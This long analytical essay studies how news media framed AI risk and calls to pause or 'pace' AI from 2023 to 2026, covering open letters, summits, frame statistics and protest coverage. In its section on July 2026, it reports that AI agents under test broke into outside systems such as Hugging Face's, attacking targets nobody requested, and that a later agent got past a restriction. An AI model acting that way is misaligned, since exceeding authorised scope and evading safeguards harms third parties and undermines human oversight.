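Six months later, Axios reported that the companies had not slowed down, but it credited the letter with making it more normal to express deep fears about AI. It also noted that voters were telling pollsters about their concerns, the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from technology companies, and regulators from Europe to China were hurrying to finish their rules. The letter probably deserves only part of the credit, because the EU had proposed its AI Act in 2021 and people were also reacting to the products. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the people who wrote the letter had damaged their credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

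Within six months, the letter's organiser, Anthony Aguirre, had shifted his main request from companies to governments. He told Axios that a summit planned by the British government was now the best bet for "slowing down" AI, which Axios called a subtle reframing of his original goal.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released its one-sentence extinction statement on 30 May 2023. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, citing the British press, reports that hundreds of executives and academics signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement describes a danger without blaming anyone or setting a deadline, which presumably made it easier for executives who had no intention of pausing AI development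 to sign.

By 8 June, the British government was already planning a summit on AI risk. When Nerlich searched UK newspapers that day for articles about AI and existential risk, the most recent headline was about the United States joining Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's summit "to rein in 'existential' AI risk". Cheung (2025) finds in *Generative AI, generating crisis* that Britain changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis and to the idea that AI threatened humanity. If so, the warnings of early 2023 helped bring about the summit, and it is artificial to treat the letters and the summit as competing influences.

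The Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand in October 2025, when its superintelligence statement called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories included Hinton, Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. No government introduced such a ban in the months that followed.

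### What the monthly figures show

The GDELT dataset of 1.1 million articles about AI governance can show whether journalists' vocabulary changed around these dates. It has a monthly figure for each frame but numbers the months from 634 to 677. Counting from January 1970, these run from November 2022 to June 2026, which matches the period the dataset covers, so the dates look right.

The units are less clear, but the values are probably average keyword counts, adjusted for the length of each record. Some are above 1, so they can't be proportions. They can't be percentages either, because the regulation values average about 0.9, while 16.6 per cent of all articles have the regulation frame. It makes sense to compare a frame with its own past level, but a regulation value of 2 and a risk value of 1 don't mean that regulation got twice as much attention.

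| Event | Risk: month before | Risk: same month | Risk: month after | Regulation: month before | Regulation: same month | Regulation: month after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 2.13 | 1.64 | 1.22 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 1.22 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | 1.63 | 1.04 | 0.85 | 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
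| Seoul summit, May 2024 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 1.03 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 1.52 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Risk vocabulary rose slightly around the pause letter, but it had been rising by similar amounts every month since November 2022. After the extinction statement, it dipped in June and recovered to 0.43 in July. In October 2025, the month of the superintelligence statement, it was at its lowest since December 2022. Most of that month's articles came before the statement's release on 22 October, but November and December were barely higher.

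Regulation vocabulary reached its highest level in the series in February 2023, the month before the pause letter, and was falling when the letter came out. It's not obvious why. The main topics Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues list for that month are ChatGPT's popularity, the race between companies to build chatbots, and changes and a new model at Meta, none of them about legislation. Schools and employers were writing rules for ChatGPT at the time, which could have raised the count of words like "policy" and "ban" without government involvement.

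The risk value also spiked in June 2025, rising from 0.33 in May to 0.87 before falling to 0.26 in July. Google's search scores for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped in the same month, so the news figures make a real burst of interest somewhat more plausible than the search data alone did, but they don't explain why the search scores stayed high until August.

### Did the Bletchley summit matter more than the letters?

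The biggest jump in the series came in October 2023, when the risk value rose from 0.41 to 1.63, just before governments met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Nothing comparable happened after either letter, but there are several reasons to doubt that a government summit shifts risk framing far more than a public appeal does.

Most of the rise came before the summit opened, and the average for November and December (0.95) was slightly lower than for September and October (1.02). The summit may still have caused the rise through advance publicity. In late October, Sunak gave a speech on the dangers of AI and his government published a paper on them. A simple comparison of the months before and after the summit would suggest that it didn't cause the rise.

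The meeting at Bletchley Park was officially called the AI Safety Summit. Since the dataset's frames depend on extracted names and quotations, an article about the guest list could count as risk coverage just because it named the event, if "safety" or "AI safety" is on the list of risk words. The embedding check would probably not remove many of these articles, since the name pushes the text towards safety. The pause letter's official title, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", contains neither "risk" nor "safety", so quoting it would not add either word to an article.

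President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, shortly before the summit. Its title begins with "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy". An event study can hardly separate the order from the summit, because treating them as separate milestones would leave two days between them for comparison under the matched windows described earlier.

The mix of articles may also have changed. Nearly every article about a meeting of governments contains a policy word and so passes the dataset's filter, while a short item about Musk asking companies to pause might not. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a study by Xian and colleagues, which found that British and Australian coverage of generative AI focused more on regulation and security, and American coverage more on business. A summit in England could therefore bring in more British articles and raise the average even if no journalist wrote differently.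 In October the regulation value doubled, the misinformation value more than doubled, and the value for innovation and opportunity rose by half, while only the economic frame fell. Something seems to have raised most of the values at once, though risk rose much more than the rest.

The risk value also peaked in January 2024, even though no summit took place that month. It reached 1.52, nearly as high as in October. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues list a World Health Organization warning about generative AI among the month's main topics.

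These figures are also averages per article. If the pause letter doubled the number of articles about AI but the new articles resembled the old ones, the averages would not change. The letters could therefore have increased attention to AI risk substantially without affecting this series.

Topic lists don't settle the matter. The list by Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues mentions the pause call only in passing, in an item about Musk starting his own AI project in April 2023. The Bletchley summit is missing from the topics for November 2023, when the big stories included OpenAI's dismissal and reinstatement of its chief executive, Sam Altman. But their search required a term such as "generative AI" or "large language model" in the headline or roughly the first 300 characters. The pause letter was about "giant AI experiments" and the summit was about "frontier AI", so the search would have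 missed many articles about either.

Risk vocabulary became much more common in coverage of AI governance in October 2023 and stayed common for about a year. Its value had never been above 0.44 before that month, but it was above 0.5 in 12 of the 13 months from October 2023 to October 2024. The summit lasted only two days, but the new institutions announced around that time may explain why the vocabulary stayed common. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute, and every later article about one of them could add to the count. That would partly be an effect of having "safety" in the names and partly the kind of lasting change that Baumgartner and Jones expect after a burst of attention. The names can't be the whole explanation, because the value fell to 0.30 in November 2024, three months before Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.

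The most useful check would be to count the articles again with the official names removed, which wouldn't be difficult. If the October rise became much smaller, the summit's apparent effect would mostly come from counting its title. I expect some of the rise would remain, because British ministers were saying a lot about catastrophic risks that month.

### From "safety" to "action" and "impact"

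Over the next two years, governments shifted their emphasis from the dangers of AI towards its benefits. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration warning of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, safety shared the agenda with innovation and inclusion. France called its February 2025 summit in Paris the AI Action Summit and gave much more attention to investment and public benefit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates there that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. India called its February 2026 summit in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit and concentrated on development and wider access to the technology.

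If journalists had changed their framing as the summits did, risk vocabulary should have declined while talk of innovation grew. The next table gives the average of the monthly values for each period.

| Frame | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and safety | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Regulation and governance | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Innovation and opportunity | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
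| Economic competition and labour | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Risk divided by regulation | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

The risk value in early 2026 was less than half its 2024 level, but the innovation value also fell and then stayed flat instead of rising. The decline in risk vocabulary began in November 2024, before Vance's speech at the Paris summit, so the speech can't have started it. The American election that month is one possible cause, as it changed which AI policies reporters in Washington had to write about. I wouldn't rely much on this explanation without daily figures.

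Since all four values were lower in early 2026 than in 2023, part of the decline may have nothing to do with framing. Once articles about banks, hospitals and elections start to mention AI, more of the dataset will mention it only briefly, and the average number of keywords will fall for every frame. Dividing the risk value by the regulation value removes any change that affects both equally. This ratio rose in 2024, fell in 2025, and rose slightly in early 2026.

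Mainstream reporting on generative AI also fell in volume, and Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues found that it had nearly halved by March 2025. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* describes a similar shift over the two years after the launch, from excitement about a novelty to steady attention from institutions. Both findings fit the later stages of Downs's cycle, in which interest declines but stays above its original level.

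*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) finds that articles related to AI risk made up 0.31 per cent of the Wall Street Journal in 2016 and 7.70 per cent in 2025, with a particularly sharp rise after 2022. This seems to contradict the GDELT values, but the Journal figures are shares of everything the newspaper published, while the GDELT values describe only articles about AI governance. If AI grew from 2 to 20 per cent of a newspaper's articles while the proportion of those AI articles that discuss risk fell from a half to a third, articles discussing AI risk would still rise from 1 per cent of the whole newspaper to nearly 7.

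## How large have AI protests been, and how were they reported?

Street protests against advanced AI have grown from almost nothing since 2023. PauseAI, an international group, began that year to demand a pause in developing the most capable, or "frontier", AI systems. Only two people came to its first protest in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's London office. One of them, Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK, described that day to a local reporter in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026).

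*Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) reports that protesters in thirteen countries, including the United States, Brazil, Germany and Norway, demanded a pause in May 2024. The number of countries shows how far the campaign had spread but gives little indication of the size of the crowds, because a dozen people in each country would have been enough.

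PauseAI doesn't allow civil disobedience. Some activists thought this was too cautious and started Stop AI in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024. Its members blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices several times between October 2024 and February 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*.

In September 2025 a few people got international coverage by going on hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI who had left the group in August, began a strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. Days later Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began one outside Google DeepMind in London. Neither company responded. Morgan (2026) writes that Reichstadter took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days, and that the outlets covering the strikes included Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge.

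The first sizeable marches came in 2026. In late February, PauseAI and a new British group, Pull the Plug, led a march past the offices of AI companies around King's Cross in London. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* covered it at length, and *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (Evans, 2026) was much less friendly. Trazzi then started Stop the AI Race, which marched in San Francisco in March and again on 11 July. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) covered the March protest for local television.

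A broader coalition, including PauseAI and Stop AI, backed the July march. Coverage abroad included reports by Financial Express (2026), Hindustan Times (*Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*) and, in German, rf-news (*San Francisco*). In November PauseAI UK marched from the BBC to the prime minister's office in Downing Street (News, *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns*, 2026).

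| Date | Place | Organiser | Main demand | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London | PauseAI UK | The government should stop companies developing the next generation of AI | Foot: 2 |
| May 2024 | Thirteen countries | PauseAI | A pause in AI development | – |
| September 2025 | San Francisco and London | Individual hunger strikers | Anthropic should stop at once; DeepMind's head should support a conditional pause | Morgan names 2 |
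| February 2026 | London | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | Company heads should support a pause; citizens' assemblies should decide how AI develops | Evans: 100 at the opening rally; Transformer: 300 at the peak; Pull the Plug: 500 over the day |
| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Company heads should promise to pause if all the others do | Campbell: dozens; Trazzi: nearly 200 |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race and other groups | The same promise | Hindustan Times: over 200; rf-news: about 350; Financial Express: about 400 |
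| 21 November 2026 | London | PauseAI UK | A halt to frontier AI, and tighter regulation | A News: hundreds |

The three figures for February could all be right, because they measure different things. Evans counted people at a rally before the march set off. The figure of 300 estimates attendance at the busiest moment, and the organisers' 500 includes an indoor assembly afterwards, where participants discussed their fears about AI in small groups. The peak figure is the most suitable for comparing the march with others.

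The July figures are harder to reconcile. Few reporters who believed 400 people attended would write "over 200", the figure the Hindustan Times took from the San Francisco Chronicle, though the two are technically compatible. None of the three reports explains how anybody counted, so it is impossible to say how fast the San Francisco protests grew. The crowd barely grew in four months if Trazzi's figure for March and the lowest figure for July are right, but it grew more than sixfold if "dozens" meant 60 people and the highest July figure is right.

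The growth is clearer in London. PauseAI's protest there in the summer of 2025 attracted only a few dozen people, while even the lowest figure for February 2026 is 100. Organisers in both cities claimed record turnouts. Trazzi called the March event the biggest AI safety protest in American history, rf-news made almost the same claim for July, and a speaker in London told the crowd it was the largest "anti-robot" march ever. These claims may well be true, but the previous records were very low. Transformer's reporter called the London numbers tiny compared with other recent protests in the city.

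One participant in the March event thought nearly everyone came because they knew someone else who was going. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* compares this to getting friends to watch your band at a local bar. If the participant is right, attendance depends heavily on the organisers' social circles and is a poor measure of how many people share their worries.

Support can also surge without many people joining a march. In September 2026, after a run of alarming news about AI, Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. Its march two months later drew hundreds. Even if every marcher was a new recruit, they made up at most a few per cent of those who had signed up. The July march took place days before the public learned that AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,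 so it can't have benefited from that alarm.

### More worries, fewer demands

Stop AI's declared aim is a permanent international ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Its early slogans were about death, and one banner read "AI Will Kill Us All". In autumn 2025 the group elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who said that people "just kind of shut down" when they get too scared. According to Morgan, the group has since talked more about autonomous weapons, surveillance, job losses and the resources AI uses.

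The protesters' beliefs may have changed less than their message. Wynd Kaufmyn, a Stop AI organiser who taught computer science for over 40 years, told a press conference in November 2025 that there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. A few months later she told Morgan that the real trouble was "corporations running the world", and that the group didn't want its message to be all doom.

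The February march in London mixed these concerns from the start. PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk, and its organising director also warned about autonomous weapons. A group of picture-book authors and illustrators complained that AI companies were taking their work from the internet, and one had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". Many marchers brought up data centres and the water they use. One speaker, a lecturer who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, hardly mentioned AI.

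Speeches are not a reliable guide to what a crowd cares about. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI was widely reported that week, but the marchers Transformer's reporter asked hadn't been following it.

This breadth can disappoint people who came about one issue. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* describes marching because of extinction and feeling afterwards that the event had mostly been about disliking billionaire technology bosses. The marcher's feelings about having gone depended partly on whether the press focused on extinction, which would make it seem worthwhile, or on bad billionaires, which would make it a small regret.

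By the autumn PauseAI UK and Pull The Plug, partners in February, had called separate marches with noticeably different messages. In November, PauseAI UK's marchers carried placards such as "AI is an extinction threat", and the three marchers Yeni Şafak quotes all spoke about extinction or a threat to humanity. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the invitation to a march planned for 5 December, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright, public services and the environment, but doesn't mention extinction. The groups had not necessarily fallen out, and some people may go to both marches.

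Stop the AI Race kept the wide range of worries but reduced its demands to one. It wants the head of each major AI company to promise publicly to pause frontier development if every other major laboratory in the world credibly does the same. Executives often say they can't pause because a rival would overtake them. The promise addresses that objection because the companies would have to pause only once all of them had made it and could verify that the others were keeping it.

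That is also its weakness, because a single refusal, for example by a Chinese laboratory, releases everyone else. The "credibly" requirement would also be hard to meet, because somebody would have to check that no company was secretly training a larger model. The Hindustan Times describes the group's wider plan as an international agreement that includes China. People could keep using existing systems, and researchers would move from building larger models to narrower applications and safety work.

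The demand combines the protest and policy framings in an unusual way, because it puts public pressure on named executives but takes into account that competition makes it hard for any one of them to stop. The writer Robin Sloan joined the July march largely because the demand was so clear, and in *Stop AI march* admires the protest movement for having an objective that somebody could conceivably meet.

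Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has come closest to making the public commitment that Stop The AI Race wants. In January 2026 a journalist asked him about a collective pause, and he answered "I think so". In the invitation to its July march, the group counts this as a success, because a conditional pause had been the main request of the DeepMind protest in September 2025. The invitation also quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones involved. Neither remark is the commitment the group wants.

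Reporters had difficulty conveying even one simple demand accurately. Campbell's report for local television included the demand's condition. The Hindustan Times left it out, writing that marchers wanted regulation and a halt at AI's current level. The Financial Express quoted the demand word for word, but said in the next paragraph that protesters wanted companies to restrict all new training. Some marchers carried signs saying "It's not too late to regulate", so the reporters weren't simply careless.

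### The protest paradigm

Communication researchers call one common way of reporting demonstrations the protest paradigm. Joseph Chan and Chin-Chuan Lee introduced the term in the 1980s in a study of Hong Kong newspapers, and Douglas McLeod and James Hertog developed it in work on American coverage of anarchist protests. In such reports, journalists dwell on noise, disorder, arrests and what the protesters look like. They rely on the police and other officials for their account, portray the protesters as out of step with ordinary people, and give the demands a sentence or two. This is partly because journalists tend to report what is new, and a scuffle happened that day while the demand may be years old.

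The protest paradigm is about how journalists present protesters, which is separate from the protest framing of AI risk. A columnist can mock a march and still tell readers that its organisers want companies to stop.

Evans's column on the February march fits the pattern. Its title suggests misery, and it opens with the cold weather, a speaker's leather skirt and her promise of a hot meal. Evans calls the event a "stop-the-bots" demonstration. He includes the call for regulation as part of a chant. He was writing to entertain, so it would be unfair to expect him to explain the case for a pause.

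Transformer, a publication about AI policy, also described the spectacle, including a cyclist playing Daft Punk at the back and diners gaping from a burger restaurant. But most of its report is about who came, what they wanted and whether such different people could stay together. It also treats Pull the Plug's proposal seriously but expresses doubt, noting that citizens' assemblies have rarely made much progress in earlier movements.

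Yeni Şafak's report on the November march is close to the opposite of the paradigm. It doesn't mention clothes or police. It gives most of its space to the arguments of three marchers and includes no reply from a minister or company representative. One marcher concedes that his fears sound like science fiction, then explains why he wants an immediate moratorium on training larger systems.

Yeni Şafak reported in its first sentence that the marchers demanded a pause, while A News said in its headline about the same march that they called for stricter regulation. Both descriptions were accurate. A program sorting headlines by keyword would probably put A News under policy, even though it was describing people protesting with placards outside Downing Street.

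These few reports can't show how common the paradigm is in coverage of AI protests. A proper study would need a full collection of reports and several people coding them independently. It would also have to separate columns from news, because most of the contrast between Evans and Yeni Şafak could come from that difference.

### Arrests and a conviction

KQED's December 2025 report on Reichstadter's arrest only partly fits the paradigm, although one would most expect to find it in coverage of arrests. The report says he was arrested for allegedly defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI's premises, but it also explains at length why he and his co-defendants feared for humanity. They admitted blocking the doors and said they were going to trial to raise awareness. A member of their defence team had already made national news by serving Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a subpoena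 on a theatre stage.

By June 2026 a jury had convicted Kaufmyn of trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse, over a protest outside OpenAI's office on 22 February 2025. Stop AI had said that the trial would be the first time a jury considered the extinction threat from AI, but the verdict was about her conduct at the protest, not whether AI is dangerous.

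The prosecutor's account differs from KQED's, and each leaves out a fact that affects how serious the offence seems. SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business After Chaining Doors* describes the verdict as rejecting the idea that protesters are allowed to endanger public safety. It says police offered to let the group continue on the public pavement a few feet away, which KQED doesn't mention. KQED reports that the protest took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, which the prosecutor leaves out.

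In August, IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) called Kaufmyn the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. She may be the first sentenced to jail by a court, but Reichstadter was already being held without bond in San Francisco County Jail in December 2025. The article's summary also says that Kaufmyn locked OpenAI's doors, but KQED reported that Reichstadter put a chain through the handles and locked it, and that Kaufmyn was among the people police detained in front of the door.

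### The November 2025 lockdown and other alleged threats

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after threats. KQED reported that authorities believed the threats came from Sam Kirchner, another co-founder of Stop AI. The same day, a judge issued a warrant for Kirchner's arrest because he had missed a court hearing about the door-blocking charges. The next day Stop AI said that Kirchner had assaulted a member and that it feared he might get a weapon to use against people working on superintelligence.

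The rest is less certain. The account of the assault comes from Stop AI. Hall, who says Kirchner hit him, is also the source for Kirchner's reported remark that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Members of the group later told Morgan that they knew of no specific threats. None of these reports describes Kirchner attacking anyone at an AI company. Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal article that also covers events of April 2026, reported that nobody yet knew where he was.

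Some outlets presented suspicions about Kirchner as more certain than they were. City Journal, published by a conservative think tank, wrote that it was unclear whether he was the man who had made threats near an OpenAI office, but in the next paragraph called him "an actual would-be assassin, perhaps armed". It also said he had tried to buy a weapon with Stop AI's money, whereas the statement KQED quotes says only that the group feared he might get one. Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run* described him as hiding from police, though nobody knew where he was or why he had left.

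The same slippage happened in April 2026, after someone allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Nobody was hurt, and prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder and other crimes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) used "accused" in its headline, though it also called him an "AI doomer". The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) stated the accusation as fact in its headline and wrote "allegedly" only further down.

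PauseAI said that the suspect had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted some 34 messages. It said that none of them explicitly called for violence, though it had flagged one as ambiguous. There is no sign that PauseAI had any part in the attack.

Omni's headline says that AI activists are turning to violence. The article cites Kirchner's disappearance, the attack on Altman's home and shots fired at an Indianapolis politician's house, where somebody left a note opposing data centres. When the article appeared, Kirchner was missing, the person accused of attacking Altman's home was awaiting trial and the Indianapolis shooter had not been identified.

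## What drew attention after the AI agent break-ins of July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into outside computer systems, including Hugging Face's. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The public learned the following week that the agents were OpenAI's. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during tests. OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed reports on 26 August.

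People in the AI industry reacted within days. The wider public seems to have paid most attention about eight weeks later, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everybody.

Commentators disagreed about what had gone wrong. Ortutay (2026) notes in the Associated Press report *A timeline of developments in AI safety* that industry critics blamed poor security at the companies, while others worried that agents could break away and pursue their own aims. Poor security suggests a need for better containment and perhaps legal liability, but the possibility of agents pursuing their own aims makes a stronger case for slowing development.

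### The employees' letter

On 28 July, 12 days after Hugging Face's announcement, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the launch-day list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and two of his co-founders at Anthropic among the signatories. The software developer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324.

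The full text of the employees' letter appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees argued that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until nobody understands or controls the results. They said society might then need more time, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, nor did it mention the break-ins.

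OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, but most of their staff did not sign it. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on staff numbers on LinkedIn, that 9.8 per cent of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Those staff numbers presumably include salespeople and lawyers, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher.

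The text was vague enough that people with very different aims could sign it. One OpenAI employee wrote that he was not in favour of stopping and would fight a permanent pause. Another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures.

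Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction, thought the statement's wording gave up too much. He objected that it opens with AI's potential benefits, and compared this to engineers praising a bridge's effect on commuting while experts argue over whether it will collapse. He also disliked the phrase "emerging risks", because a reader could take it to mean today's security failures even if a signatory took it to mean the end of humanity.

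Journalists mostly replaced "pace" with a more familiar word. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, more carefully wrote that they wanted tools to slow it if that ever became necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they had not asked for a stop or a pause. CNN's headline made the employees' request sound considerably stronger than it was.

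### Company pauses and Amodei's essay

The companies paused some of their own work. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its latest models, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026) and reporting by Axios. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after another agent got past a restriction. The Associated Press linked that pause to incidents earlier in the summer instead.

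These pauses belong mainly to the technical framing, but they also give some reason to doubt the claim that no company can slow down alone. OpenAI was evidently able to pause some of its work for a couple of weeks, though that is weak evidence about whether it could stop everything for six months.

On 8 September the Wall Street Journal published a warning by Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just left Anthropic. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons why he had changed his mind about speed. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and the OpenAI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

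He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including on how to verify it.

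Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* adds that Musk thought companies could hold back new capabilities from the public but that research itself was unlikely to slow. Pacing releases is different from pacing development, and an unreleased model can still break out during a test. Musk's agreement therefore may not have covered most of what Amodei meant by pacing.

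### Washington, the United Nations and the protests that followed

Some state legislators had adopted the new vocabulary before the essay appeared. In a letter of 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to coordinate and pace the frontier. Five weeks after the employees had asked government to build the tools for a slowdown, these legislators were asking the companies to arrange one.

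Members of Congress wanted explanations. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz quotes Soares's account of a Washington meeting that was planned with one representative but drew about six, who asked how much time was left and what they should do. Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, according to the Associated Press.

President Trump rejected a slowdown, replying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times complained that Amodei's plan was an attempt to hold China back. Alberto quotes both in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The US and Chinese governments still agreed later that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

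On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) and other reports, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It kept some of the checks that Amodei had proposed but did not limit the speed of AI development.

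Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* announced a walkout across the United States for 20 October, with partners including National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters wanted a freeze and better regulation from Congress.

Stop the AI Race returned to the same building on 14 November. Earlier in the year it had asked company heads to promise a conditional pause. *Stop The AI Race*, enikos.gr's Greek version of a report by the news agency AFP, describes a new demand for a treaty between the United States and China banning superintelligence, which Trump and Xi Jinping could start negotiating at a summit the following week.

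On 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading, protesters gathered in New York and San Francisco. One group in San Francisco wanted a worldwide ban on AI systems that improve themselves, according to Elbadil's Arabic report *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026). PauseAI UK marched in London two days later.

In a second essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI, and pacing the frontier in general. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable.

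### What changes when "pause" becomes "pace"?

The employees and the protesters described the problem in much the same way but proposed very different remedies. At the November rally, a former software engineer told AFP that if only Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI would take the lead, and if only the United States slowed down, China would. The employees had made almost the same argument in July.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | What should happen | Who should act |
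|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | AI company employees | Build tools that could pace AI later | The US government, with other countries |
| 4 September | Sponsors of three state laws | Pace the frontier | The laboratories, together |
| 12 September | Amodei | Slow the growth of capabilities without halting training | Companies first, then governments |
| 20 October | Irreplaceable and partners | Freeze AI now | Companies and Congress |
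| 14 November | Stop the AI Race | Ban superintelligence by treaty | The United States and China |
| 21 November | A marcher quoted by Yeni Şafak | Pause now | Regulators, through international cooperation |
| November | Amodei | Pass a law that includes speed limits, but no pause | The US government |

A pause is fairly easy to define, since a company is either training a larger model or it isn't, although outsiders may have trouble finding out which. A slower pace is a matter of degree. If a company released a much stronger model every six months instead of every four, it would release two a year instead of three. That is clearly slower, but a protester who wants training to stop would have gained very little. Amodei himself wrote that progress would "still seem fast".

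The words "pause" and "pace" also differ in who they leave with the burden of proof. After a pause, somebody has to show that training can safely resume, but while a company is pacing itself, training continues and somebody else has to show that it is going too fast.

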